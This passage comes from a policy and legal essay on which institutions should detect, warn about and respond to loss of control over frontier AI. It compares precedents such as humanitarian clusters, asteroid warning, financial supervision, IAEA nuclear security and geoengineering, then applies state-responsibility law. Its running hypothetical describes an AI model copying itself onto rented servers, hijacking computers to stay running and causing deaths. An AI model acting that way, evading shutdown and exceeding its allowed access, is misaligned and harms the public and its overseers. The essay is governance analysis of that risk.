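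Other differences make matters worse. Few bodies can assess a frontier model or act against its developer, so the relevant group is closer in size to Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three than to her groups of a hundred. Some governments like to lead, but accusing an ally's company of losing control of its model probably brings less recognition than hosting a summit. AI incidents can also be as hard to interpret as the seizure was. Afterwards, 26 of the 65 participants said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 said they had suspected it was fake.

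The model also assumes that one actor is enough, which is roughly true of detecting a problem or raising the alarm. It is false for a shutdown that has to happen in three countries at once, where each government may hold back because its own effort is useless unless the others join in. Bergstrom and colleagues likewise note that their eager volunteers overcome the problem unless a task needs widespread participation. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore a better explanation for a missing warning than for a failed joint response.

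### What changes when one actor is named

Kopányi-Peuker notes that, besides the equilibrium in the table, the game has N equilibria in which exactly one player acts and the rest abstain. In these, the job always gets done without duplicated effort. But there is one such equilibrium for each player, and players who cannot coordinate have no way to choose among them.

Naming an actor in advance settles who will act. If everyone expects the named actor to act, the others can safely abstain. The named actor knows they will abstain, so it gets b − c if it acts and nothing if it doesn't. It will act without being threatened as long as its own benefit, b, exceeds the cost, c.

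If the cost of acting, c, exceeds the benefit to the named actor, b, naming it is not enough to make it act. Suppose the actor also loses an amount s, in money, reputation or office, whenever it does nothing. It will then act if c is less than b + s. If s is greater than c, it will act whatever it expects the others to do, because the penalty for doing nothing exceeds the cost of acting. A designated owner is an institution expressly charged with a risk and answerable for how it is handled. Both conditions are necessary, because the charge lets it know that nobody else will act, and being answerable supplies s.

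Naming one actor as responsible may lead the others to stop paying attention. If they stand down completely, the group is only as reliable as the named actor. In that case, with five identical actors and c/b at 0.3, naming one is an improvement if it fails less than 22% of the time. With two actors, it has to fail less than 9% of the time. An underfunded agency, or one that a powerful member can block, might fail more often than that. A backup helps only if it doesn't rely on the named actor, since operators of redundant safeguards can be tempted to shirk in the same way. A provider of last resort, which has a duty to step in when the named actor fails, avoids some of this problem because its task is also defined beforehand.

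Thompson, who was concerned with blame, reached a similar remedy. He proposed using inquiries mainly to redesign institutions, and appointing particular people as overseers who watch for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, "we will know whom to blame", even where many people caused the failure. He thought that this required new offices, not just an added line in existing job descriptions, and admitted that this was an ironic answer to a problem of too many hands. No authority above states can create such an office, so the governments that now wait for each other would have to agree on whom to appoint. That agreement would still be easier to reach before an incident than during one, when everyone can see how large the burden is and who would bear it.

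### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously, sees the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and can then revise. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

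For each risk, the panel scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility combined the obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did "governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, for most of them. Members of the public who are affected by AI but do not use it received only 2 or 3, although the panel judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. Cloud and data providers also received comparatively low scores, although Bollinger and colleagues consider cloud traffic the best place to look for a system that has escaped its operators.

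Saeri and colleagues see two ways to interpret a result that assigns responsibility to several actors. These actors could form layers of defence, each catching what the others miss. Or they could form an "accountability sink", a term from Dan Davies's 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, in which responsibility shared by many ends up with nobody. They worry that developers and governments will weaken together instead of compensating for each other. A developer that takes precautions alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason to lobby for weaker rules, and a government that gives in to the lobbying removes the pressure on every developer. They recommend leaving primary responsibility with developers and governments and treating everyone else as an additional layer.

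The researchers warn of an accountability sink, but the survey did not measure one. It collected experts' opinions about who should act and did not check who does. The panel was also 79% European or North American, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

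The broad categories matter more than any of this for international governance. "Governance actors" groups the European Commission, the US Commerce Department and ISO together. The experts could agree almost unanimously that this category is responsible while each body in it assumed they meant one of the others.

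## Global risks that had no responsible body before AI

Before frontier AI, there were other dangers that several institutions could have handled but none had to. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) notes that governments tend to deal with global risks one hazard at a time. Each new hazard therefore raises the question of who is responsible for it. Governments have faced that question over asteroids, financial crises, nuclear terrorism, solar geoengineering and people displaced by war, and most of their answers have been in place long enough to have a track record.

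### People displaced inside their own countries

People who flee a war by crossing a border are refugees, and the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) has a mandate from the General Assembly to organise help for them. Those who flee but remain in their own country are internally displaced people, and responsibility for them stays with the national government, which may be too weak to help or may have driven them out itself. Other agencies could bring food, medicine or tents, but for a long time none was required to make sure that anyone did. The number of internally displaced people rose from an estimated 24 million in 1992 to 71 million at the end of 2022.

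Internally displaced people die at much higher rates than refugees do. Heudtlass, Speybroeck and Guha-Sapir (2016), in *Excess mortality in refugees, internally displaced persons and resident populations*, took 1,759 death rates that aid agencies had estimated in emergencies between 1998 and 2012 and divided each by the national death rate for the same country and year. The median ratio was 2.5 for internally displaced people, 1.51 for residents who stayed at home and 0.94 for refugees, so refugees died at about the normal rate for their host country. The pattern was similar in the six countries with data on all three groups.

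The lack of an agency responsible for internally displaced people cannot fully explain the difference between their death rate of 2.5 and the refugee rate of 0.94. Residents had no agency of their own either, yet they died at lower rates than internally displaced people. Refugees have also usually escaped the fighting, while internally displaced people often haven't. Heudtlass and colleagues left open whether the low figure for refugees reflects successful aid or weaknesses in the data.

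UN leaders knew about the gap and did name people to deal with it. From 1989 the senior UN official in each country had the task of coordinating aid to displaced people, and in 1994 the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who leads the UN's humanitarian work, received the global role. The UN decided against putting one agency in charge. Under a policy of December 1999, according to IASC's *Implementing the Collaborative Response to Situations of Internal Displacement* (2020), each organisation would contribute on the basis of its own mandate and expertise. (The IASC, or Inter-Agency Standing Committee, is the forum in which UN agencies and other large aid organisations coordinate.)

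Displaced people had a responsible official at both levels, but neither official could order an agency to act. In 2005 the Secretary-General observed, much as his predecessor had years earlier, that displaced people's needs often "fall into the cracks between different humanitarian bodies". A review that year found that the system depended on goodwill and consensus. Nobody was responsible for camp management, emergency shelter, protection from abuse, or helping people return home.

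The agencies responded with the cluster approach. A cluster is a group of organisations that work on one kind of aid, such as water or shelter, under a lead agency. IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) lists nine clusters. UNICEF led on nutrition and on water and sanitation, the World Health Organization on health, and the World Food Programme on logistics, while UNHCR led on shelter, camps and protection for people displaced by conflict. Food aid and refugees were left out of the clusters because they already had clear leaders. The leads answered to the Emergency Relief Coordinator globally and to the UN's humanitarian coordinator in each country.

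The term "provider of last resort" comes from this reform. When the agencies divided up the clusters in September 2005, each lead agreed to be the "first port of call" and the "provider of last resort" in its sector, according to Forced Migration Review. The term resembles "lender of last resort", the much older name for a central bank that lends to banks in a panic when nobody else will.

IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'* sets out the duty in two steps. A lead that finds a critical gap first calls on its partners to fill it. If they don't, the lead may have to fill the gap itself, depending on how urgent it is. This applies only if the lead has access to the area, enough security to work there, and money. Otherwise, it need only keep pressing for what it lacks and explain to everyone concerned why the gap remains. Unlike a central bank, which can create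 the money it lends, a cluster lead has to ask donors for funds.

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) would not make even this limited promise. It agreed to "convene" the work on shelter after natural disasters but refused to be a cluster lead or a provider of last resort, because it did not accept open-ended obligations. The refusal suggests that in 2006 at least some people expected the duty to have practical consequences.

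*Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) drew on more than 400 interviews and visits to four countries to assess the practice of naming a lead agency for each sector of humanitarian aid. It found that leads now paid attention to their whole sector, had become better at finding gaps and had steered partners towards them. But it found "no observable increase in ultimate accountability". No poorly performing agency in the countries examined had given up its lead at the coordinator's request. Because large gaps stayed open, most leads saw little practical relevance in their duty to fill gaps as a last resort. Funding was short from the start. Donors gave $25 million of the $38.6 million that the leads requested in 2006 to build up their capacity, and by October 2007 they had given about a third of the $62.5 million requested for that year.

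Three years later, *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2* (Steets, Grünewald et al., 2010) was slightly more favourable. It studied six countries and concluded that the benefits already slightly outweighed the costs, which came to less than 1% of humanitarian aid. Aid workers named predictable leadership as one of the main gains because they now knew whom to call. But clusters often shut out local organisations and weakened existing coordination, and accountability to the humanitarian coordinators was still weak.

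In the most recent and harshest assessment, *Independent review of the IASC response to internal displacement*, Sida, Mooney and colleagues (2024) agreed that clusters were better than what came before, but found the system as a whole too slow and disjointed. In northern Mozambique it took four years to activate the clusters, while the number of displaced people grew from 100,000 to 646,000. Only two agencies had begun work there early. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an emergency appeal for 600,000 people came eight months after they first fled.

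Sida and colleagues also concluded that the last-resort duty did not seem to work. An agency that leads a cluster globally may claim the same role in a country where it has hardly any staff, and block a better-placed organisation from taking over. Such disputes can last for months or years because nobody settles them. The humanitarian coordinator has the formal power to appoint a different lead, but cannot tell agencies what to do and is reluctant to confront them. One respondent to the reviewers' survey said, "To make the HC accountable without making anyone accountable to the HC doesn't work". In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the agencies now knew which of them was supposed to act, but that agency still lost very little by doing nothing.

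The reviewers wanted cluster leads to name a coordinator within 72 hours of activation and send any extra coordination staff within two weeks. If a lead failed to do so, the humanitarian coordinator would be expected to give the role to someone else. This would at least attach a consequence to inaction without requiring a new treaty or agency.

Later reforms have had more to do with money. Chaiban and Waaijman (2025), in *The humanitarian Reset*, proposed cutting the existing 11 clusters and four sub-groups to eight because the system had become heavy, bureaucratic and centred on capital cities. They acknowledged that funding cuts were driving the change. They also saw that a merger can reopen a gap, and rejected combining health with nutrition because they thought it would dilute the specific goals of each. They listed the loss of expertise among the risks of the mergers they did recommend.

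Agencies have carried out much of the plan. The Global Protection Cluster has absorbed the groups on child protection, gender-based violence and mine action, and the group on housing and land rights has moved to a new cluster for shelter, land and sites. The IFRC now co-leads that cluster with the International Organization for Migration. According to the telecommunications cluster (ETC), it and the logistics cluster held workshops in December to prepare for their merger in 2026.

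Fewer clusters will not help much if the agencies leading them have no money. Donors gave $20.5 billion for humanitarian aid in 2025, down from $37 billion in 2024, according to UN figures in Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, reports in *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025) that the cuts have significantly reduced the capacity to coordinate as well as to deliver aid. The last-resort duty lapses without funding, so it is weakest in the years when gaps are most likely.

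Political attention has been just as unreliable. After 57 states wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2019 asking for more attention to displaced people, he convened a high-level panel, launched an Action Agenda in 2022 and appointed a special adviser, according to *System-wide Approach to Internal Displacement* (2024) by the CEB, the board of UN agency heads. The post was temporary, and the adviser's office has since closed, the Center for Global Development reports.

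### Asteroid impacts

Scientists could already do most of the technical work on asteroid threats, but they had no agreed way to warn governments. Astronomers, mostly funded by the US space agency NASA, had been cataloguing dangerous objects since the 1990s. No institution was responsible for warning countries without a space programme, or for bringing space agencies together if an object had to be deflected. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across, which nobody had detected, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. Some 1,500 people were hurt, mostly by broken glass.

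The UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space discussed the risk of asteroid impacts for years before it backed the creation of two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of 20 space agencies and similar bodies that could contribute to a deflection mission. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, a small part of the UN secretariat, passes IAWN's warnings to all member states and serves as SMPAG's secretariat.

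Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) describes the thresholds that both groups set in advance for acting. IAWN issues a warning if an object is larger than about 10 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG starts to assess how to deflect an object if it is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of impact within the next 50 years. Because the thresholds are fixed, officials do not have to decide under pressure whether a danger is serious enough to report, and governments cannot take offence at an official's choice to report it.

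The arrangement had its first real test in 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4. Three centres, two of them run by NASA and the European Space Agency, calculated its orbit independently. By 29 January the estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had reached 1.3%. IAWN notified the UN office that day, and the office warned every member state, which it had never had to do before. SMPAG met in late January and early February and decided it was too early to plan a mission. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% by 24 February, when IAWN sent a final notice that the asteroid posed no significant risk.

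Romana Kofler, who wrote this account for the Global Challenges Foundation, works at the UN office concerned, so her favorable view of the outcome is unsurprising, but the dates support it. The warning went out about a month after the discovery, on the day the estimate was known to exceed the threshold. The alarm later proved unnecessary, but publishing it did no visible harm to the system, perhaps because everyone could follow the numbers as they changed.

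The test covered the detection, assessment and notification steps of the oversight chain. Nobody had to decide on a deflection or carry one out. NASA showed in 2022 that deflection is possible, when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. But SMPAG can only advise, and no treaty obliges a country with the right rockets to use them to protect another. The possible impact sites of 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. An impact could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres away, and few of the countries along that line could have launched a deflection mission themselves.

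A real decision about deflection would also be much more contentious than a warning. An imperfect deflection could shift the impact from one country to another. For a large object discovered late, the best option might be a nuclear explosion, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits in space. The Security Council would probably have to settle the matter, and any of its five permanent members could veto action, as they could in an AI emergency.

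The two groups cost very little because their members cover their own expenses, which works as long as NASA continues to bear most of the expense. Astronomers have found more than 96% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, but many of the estimated 300,000 or so smaller ones remain unknown.

### Financial crises

Before 2008, almost every large bank and insurer had a supervisor, and often several, but hardly anyone supervised the risk that they would fail together. A supervisor responsible for one bank may be pleased when it sells risky assets to become safer. But if every bank sells the same assets at the same time, prices collapse and all of them are in danger, even though each has done what its own supervisor wanted.

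At the American insurer AIG, for example, state supervisors oversaw the insurance companies. A division called AIG Financial Products, run largely from London, sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan went bad. By mid-2008 its largest portfolio of these swaps covered about $440 billion of assets. The swaps worked much like insurance but did not legally count as insurance, so the state supervisors did not oversee them. A law passed in 2000 had also kept most such contracts outside the authority of the agencies that regulate securities and futures.

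The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised AIG as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank, a tiny part of its business. The agency had little experience with complex derivatives. It focused on whether AIG could bear losses that looked very unlikely, and did not ask what would happen to the banks on the other side of AIG's derivatives contracts if AIG could not pay.

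In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash to pay what it owed under the contracts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent it $85 billion almost overnight, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Taxpayers eventually got the money back with a profit. The wider crisis was far more costly, and in 2009 world output shrank for the first time in decades.

Officials disagreed afterwards about whether any agency had been responsible for AIG's financial products division. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators in March 2009 that AIG had exploited a huge gap in regulation and that nobody had overseen the division. In the same week, an official of the Office of Thrift Supervision told senators that his agency had some responsibility, which would mean that the mandate existed but the agency holding it was too weak for the job. The official's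 account fits the law better, though it is a poor defence of the arrangement. AIG's insurance companies, which had clear state supervisors, also lost heavily on mortgage bonds, so having a clear supervisor did not guarantee safety either.

International bodies also failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had a mandate to watch over the world's financial system, and the G7 had created a Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to spot dangers that crossed borders. In 2011, the IMF's own evaluation office concluded that groupthink and a belief that rich countries were unlikely to suffer a major crisis had kept the Fund from seeing the danger. When Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed, a group of economists and officials wrote to her in 2009 that individuals had mostly done their own jobs well but had failed to see how these jobs added up to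 "interconnected imbalances over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

In April 2009 the G20, a group of the largest economies, turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the EU, along with the IMF and the main standard-setting bodies. It looks for weaknesses across the financial system, coordinates new standards and checks through peer reviews whether members have adopted them. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national supervisors require those banks to hold more capital.

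The FSB cannot inspect or fine a bank. It decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It has a staff of a few dozen at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which provides most of its funds. Its standards take effect only when members write them into their own laws. This has worked reasonably well for big banks, which now hold far more capital than in 2008, because national supervisors already have legal power over the banks and the FSB only has to get the supervisors to agree.

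The record is weaker where members disagree or lose interest. AIG is an example. American authorities and the FSB both designated it as important to the whole financial system in 2013. The Americans withdrew their designation in 2017, and the FSB dropped its list of insurers in 2022 in favour of broader monitoring of the sector. This may well have been reasonable, since AIG had become much smaller. But investment funds and other firms outside banking have grown to hold about half of the world's financial assets, and they remain under looser rules than banks. When such firms rushed to sell in March 2020, central banks had to step in again.

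When Credit Suisse, a bank on the FSB's list, failed in March 2023, the named authorities acted quickly but improvised. They had been planning for such a failure since the last crisis, but the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead of using the plan that regulators had prepared for winding it down.

### Nuclear security at the IAEA

The IAEA, the usual model for a central AI agency, had a serious gap in its own field for most of its history. Its founders, who wrote its statute in 1956, worried about governments diverting nuclear material, so its inspectors check on states. Governments kept responsibility for nuclear security, which means guarding the material against thieves and saboteurs, as a matter of sovereignty.

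The IAEA published recommendations on guarding nuclear material from the 1970s, and a convention that opened for signature in 1980 set binding rules for protecting it. Those rules covered material only during international transport, so a government could guard the same material poorly at home without violating them. The gap became obvious after the Soviet Union collapsed, when guards went unpaid and stolen material began to appear on the black market. In December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA started a database of such cases the following year, and experts could visit a country to review its protection at the country's request.

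No one has used stolen material in a nuclear attack, so the gap did much less harm than it might have. The attacks of September 2001 changed what governments thought was possible. The IAEA's annual conference met the following week and asked the agency to review its work on terrorism. Six months later, in March 2002, the agency's board approved a plan of action and a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. Because the agency already had a secretariat to write the plan and a board to approve it, it could extend its work much faster than governments could have founded a new body.

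The binding rules took far longer. In 2005 the parties to the convention agreed to extend it to cover material used or stored at home and the protection of nuclear plants against sabotage. Two thirds of them had to ratify the change, and it took effect only in May 2016, after six years of summits that the United States held to press the issue.

The IAEA's powers remain modest. It writes guidance, trains guards and customs officers, and sends teams to review security only when a government invites them. It cannot penalise a state that neglects security. Voluntary contributions still fund most of this work, while members' compulsory dues fund the agency's inspections for diversion of nuclear material. Countries have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the agency's database since 1993, of which around 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Reporting is voluntary,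 so nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Armed forces hold more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and neither the convention nor the IAEA's reviews normally apply to their share. Protection is also weak in wartime. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and the IAEA stationed experts there from that September. Their reports on shelling and lost power lines were valuable, but nobody had to follow their advice.

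A central agency can therefore leave a gap open for as long as a scattered set of institutions can. Its mandate reflects the danger its founders had in mind, and its members can keep it out of any subject they consider their own business. Its advantage appeared after the shock, when there was already an institution to turn to.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most discussed version, aircraft would release tiny particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. This would lower temperatures quickly. One often-cited estimate from 2018 put the initial cost at only a few billion dollars a year, which a single country could pay. It might also shift rainfall, damage the ozone layer and weaken efforts to cut emissions. If the spraying stopped after decades, the warming it had hidden would return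 within years.

Several treaties cover parts of solar geoengineering. A 1976 convention forbids changing the environment as a weapon, but not cooling the planet for peaceful purposes. Scientific advisers to the ozone treaties assess how particles released to reflect sunlight would affect ozone. The UN climate convention covers greenhouse gases but has no rules for reflecting sunlight. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might harm biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small studies. The request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

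Switzerland has twice tried to get the UN Environment Assembly, which sets priorities for the UN's environment programme, to take up geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed that the programme assess geoengineering methods and how to govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed this, and Switzerland and its partners withdrew the draft. In 2024 it proposed a group of experts to gather information. Many African and Pacific countries objected because they wanted an agreement not to use the technology at all and feared that an official expert group would make it look respectable. Switzerland withdrew that draft as well.

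Governments have failed to assign even assessment, the second step of the oversight chain, because they could not agree whether assessing solar geoengineering would restrain it or promote it. Nobody has yet been harmed on a large scale, and the main effect so far is uncertainty. Meanwhile, two companies have started work without needing approval from any international body. The American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons with sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without asking permission, and Mexico announced a ban a few months later. Stardust Solutions reportedly raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles for use in the stratosphere.

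### How far the cases resemble AI

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in 2026.

| Risk | Trigger for action | Type of mandate | Binding force | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal displacement | UN officials in the country decide to activate clusters | A lead agency for each kind of aid, with a duty of last resort | None in law; agencies made the commitment to one another | Voluntary donations, down 45% in 2025 | Better coordination; late starts, and a last-resort duty that rarely works |
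| Asteroid impact | A fixed size and a 1% chance of impact | Warning, and advice on deflection | None | Members' own budgets, above all NASA's | Prompt warning in 2025; no test of a decision to deflect |
| Financial crisis | Regular reviews and a yearly list of the most important banks | Coordination of national supervisors | None for the FSB; national law binds the banks | A small secretariat, paid for mainly by the Bank for International Settlements | Safer large banks; looser rules for other financial firms |
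| Nuclear theft and sabotage | A request from the state concerned | Guidance, training and reviews by an existing agency | The convention binds its parties; IAEA guidance does not | Mainly voluntary contributions | Wider rules for civilian sites; military material left out |
| Solar geoengineering | None | None | A non-binding request of 2010 | None for oversight | Private activity with no international oversight |

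Five cases are too few to prove much, and a different five might look better or worse. But none of the international bodies in the table can compel a state to act on the risk, and the two with the best results, which cover asteroids and large banks, rely on national agencies that already had money and powers. The experience of displaced people between 1989 and 2005 is the clearest evidence that naming a responsible official is not enough, a lesson that does not seem to depend on the kind of risk.

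Shocks also mattered, even when they were not the catastrophe governments feared. The attacks of 2001 did not involve nuclear material, and the Chelyabinsk meteor killed nobody. Geoengineering has not had such a shock and still has no responsible body. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the first serious incidents might be enough to make governments act. The financial case is less encouraging, because governments acted only after a full crisis.

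Other lessons apply less well to AI. The 1% threshold for asteroids works because an object's path follows from well-understood physics, several centres can calculate it from public observations, and the asteroid doesn't react to being watched. No company makes money from asteroids, so none lobbies for a higher threshold. Nobody can calculate a comparable probability that a given AI model will escape control, and the company that built it holds most of the evidence. Governments could still copy the other part of the arrangement, which settles beforehand who will warn whom.

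The humanitarian clusters improved through repeated use. Agencies had used them in 36 countries by late 2009, so evaluators could see which promises failed and propose fixes. Loss of control over a frontier model would, one hopes, be much rarer. A last-resort duty for it could therefore look sound on paper, as the humanitarian one did in 2006, and go years without anyone finding out that it was empty.

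The Federal Reserve could fill the gap around AIG in a day because AIG needed money and wanted to be rescued. Money alone would not stop an AI system that had copied itself to other servers, and its developer might have reasons to deny that anything was wrong. Financial crises are also partly reversible. After 2008, output recovered, and governments had time to write the rules they should have had before.

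Nuclear security has an advantage over AI security because it protects a physical material. Highly enriched uranium is hard to make, a limited number of sites hold it, and any loss reduces a government's stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and everyone who receives the copy can make more.

Solar geoengineering is probably the closest political parallel to AI. A single country or well-funded company could act alone, the technology has real benefits that attract supporters, and some governments see any official study as a step towards approval. But cooling the planet would require years of visible aircraft flights, and the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two of the last one. Copies of an escaped AI system could run on unmonitored rented servers, and might keep running after their developer stopped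 operating.

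## Loss of control and the categories of international law

A government can have legal duties concerning a risk even if no institution is in charge of it. International law contains general rules about what states owe one another, many of which predate computers. If those rules already covered loss of control of AI, the coverage gap would be smaller than it appears from a list of AI bodies.

Suppose the American company's model that copied itself onto rented servers in Germany, India and Brazil goes on to hijack more computers to keep itself running. Hospital networks and parts of the electricity grid fail in all three countries, and hundreds of people die. Neither the company nor any government intended this, and the copies are still running. The three governments will want to know whether any state has broken the law, who should have warned them, who has to pay, and who can order a shutdown.

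### Whether a state answers for a private company

The International Law Commission (2001), a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, wrote the standard account of when a state is responsible under international law. A state is responsible when its conduct, whether an act or a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. Whatever ministries, courts and armies do counts as the state's conduct, even when officials exceed their orders. A company's conduct counts only if the company was using governmental powers the law gave it, if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

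The legal test for control is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on American support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The Court required a state to have "effective control" of the conduct in question. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), it was not enough for the state to finance, organise and equip a force, select its targets and plan an operation as a whole. A tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission kept the stricter one.

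The US government buys AI from companies and evaluates some models by agreement, which falls well short of either test of control. It is also unclear whom the government would be controlling, because the rule concerns persons and groups who act for a state, and in this scenario even the company has lost control of the system.

The result would be different if the escaped agent belonged to a defence ministry. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* explains that a state is responsible for a system that one of its own organs deploys, regardless of what carried out the individual action. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state can be responsible even before deployment, if it fails to ensure that a system it develops or buys complies with international law. Military systems fall outside the mandates of most AI bodies,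 yet the law on who is responsible for them is clearer than for commercial ones.

A state can also be responsible for failing to deal properly with the actions of private people. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation became an act of the state. A government that chose to keep escaped copies of a model running because they were useful would similarly risk a finding that the copies' actions were its own.

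The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) does not define states' duties. According to its commentary, responsibility arises only from a wrongful act, and any duty to pay for harm caused by lawful conduct requires a separate rule. The United States is therefore responsible for the deaths in the scenario only if it had a duty to prevent them and failed to fulfil it.

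### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Due diligence is a state's legal duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. Courts judge the state's conduct rather than the outcome, so a government that took such measures has met the duty even if people die.

Some of the classic cases involve private business. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a company's smelter at Trail in Canada damaged land across the border in Washington State, and arbitrators held Canada responsible. The duty extends beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

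Weak national laws do not excuse a state's failure to prevent harm. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used to raid Northern merchant ships. Britain later argued in arbitration that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on a separate set of articles, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the arbitrators objected that this view overlooked a government's duty to amend insufficient laws. In the scenario, the United States could not defend itself merely by saying that its testing centre, CAISI, cannot block a release.

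The prevention articles turn the general duty into a procedure. A state must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities on its territory, assess their risks, and notify and consult the states they might affect. It must also prepare for emergencies and warn those states without delay if one occurs. These duties cover nearly the whole oversight chain.

The articles suit AI well in several ways. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission chose not to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make it out of date. The duties are also continuing, so they can begin to apply to an activity that seemed safe at first. The Commission's example was a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. A model that gains new abilities when connected to new tools could be a similar case.

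The obstacle is that the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted this limit to exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policies. But its commentary also requires the activity itself to have a physical quality, and the harm to follow from that quality through the laws of nature rather than through an intervening policy decision. A stockpile of weapons meets this test because it might explode by accident, not because a government might fire the weapons at an enemy.

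A fire at a data centre would clearly pass. An escaped model is harder to classify because the damage results from what the software does in pursuit of a goal, which looks more like firing the weapons than like an accidental explosion. But no human decision comes between the escape and the harm, the software runs on physical machines, and a hospital losing power is a physical result. The Commission's reason for the limit also had nothing to do with such cases. The broader reading seems stronger when people die or equipment breaks, and would be much harder to defend if an escaped system only emptied bank accounts.

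Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle. A state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but the Commission judges foreseeability by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Governments also have a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the UN panel's warnings in 2026, the US government could hardly call loss of control unforeseeable, though it might argue that nobody could have foreseen how a particular system escaped control. It could also plead force majeure, meaning that an event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. That defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it.

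Germany, India and Brazil would have duties as well. Once the German government learned that copies in German data centres were attacking Brazilian hospitals, it would have to do what it reasonably could to stop them. Luo (2026) proposes that states with due diligence duties carry them out through proportionate regulation of cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. The state, not the companies, would still owe the general duty of due diligence under international law.

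The prevention articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly merely "took note" of them, according to the United Nations. They bind states only where they reflect customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

### The argument that states are already bound

Some lawyers think the lack of an AI treaty matters less than it seems because due diligence already binds every state. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, states arguably have a duty of care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctioned or someone misused it.

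The best support for this view is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The General Assembly had asked what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions and what legal consequences they face if they fail. The judges answered several objections that a government might also raise about AI.

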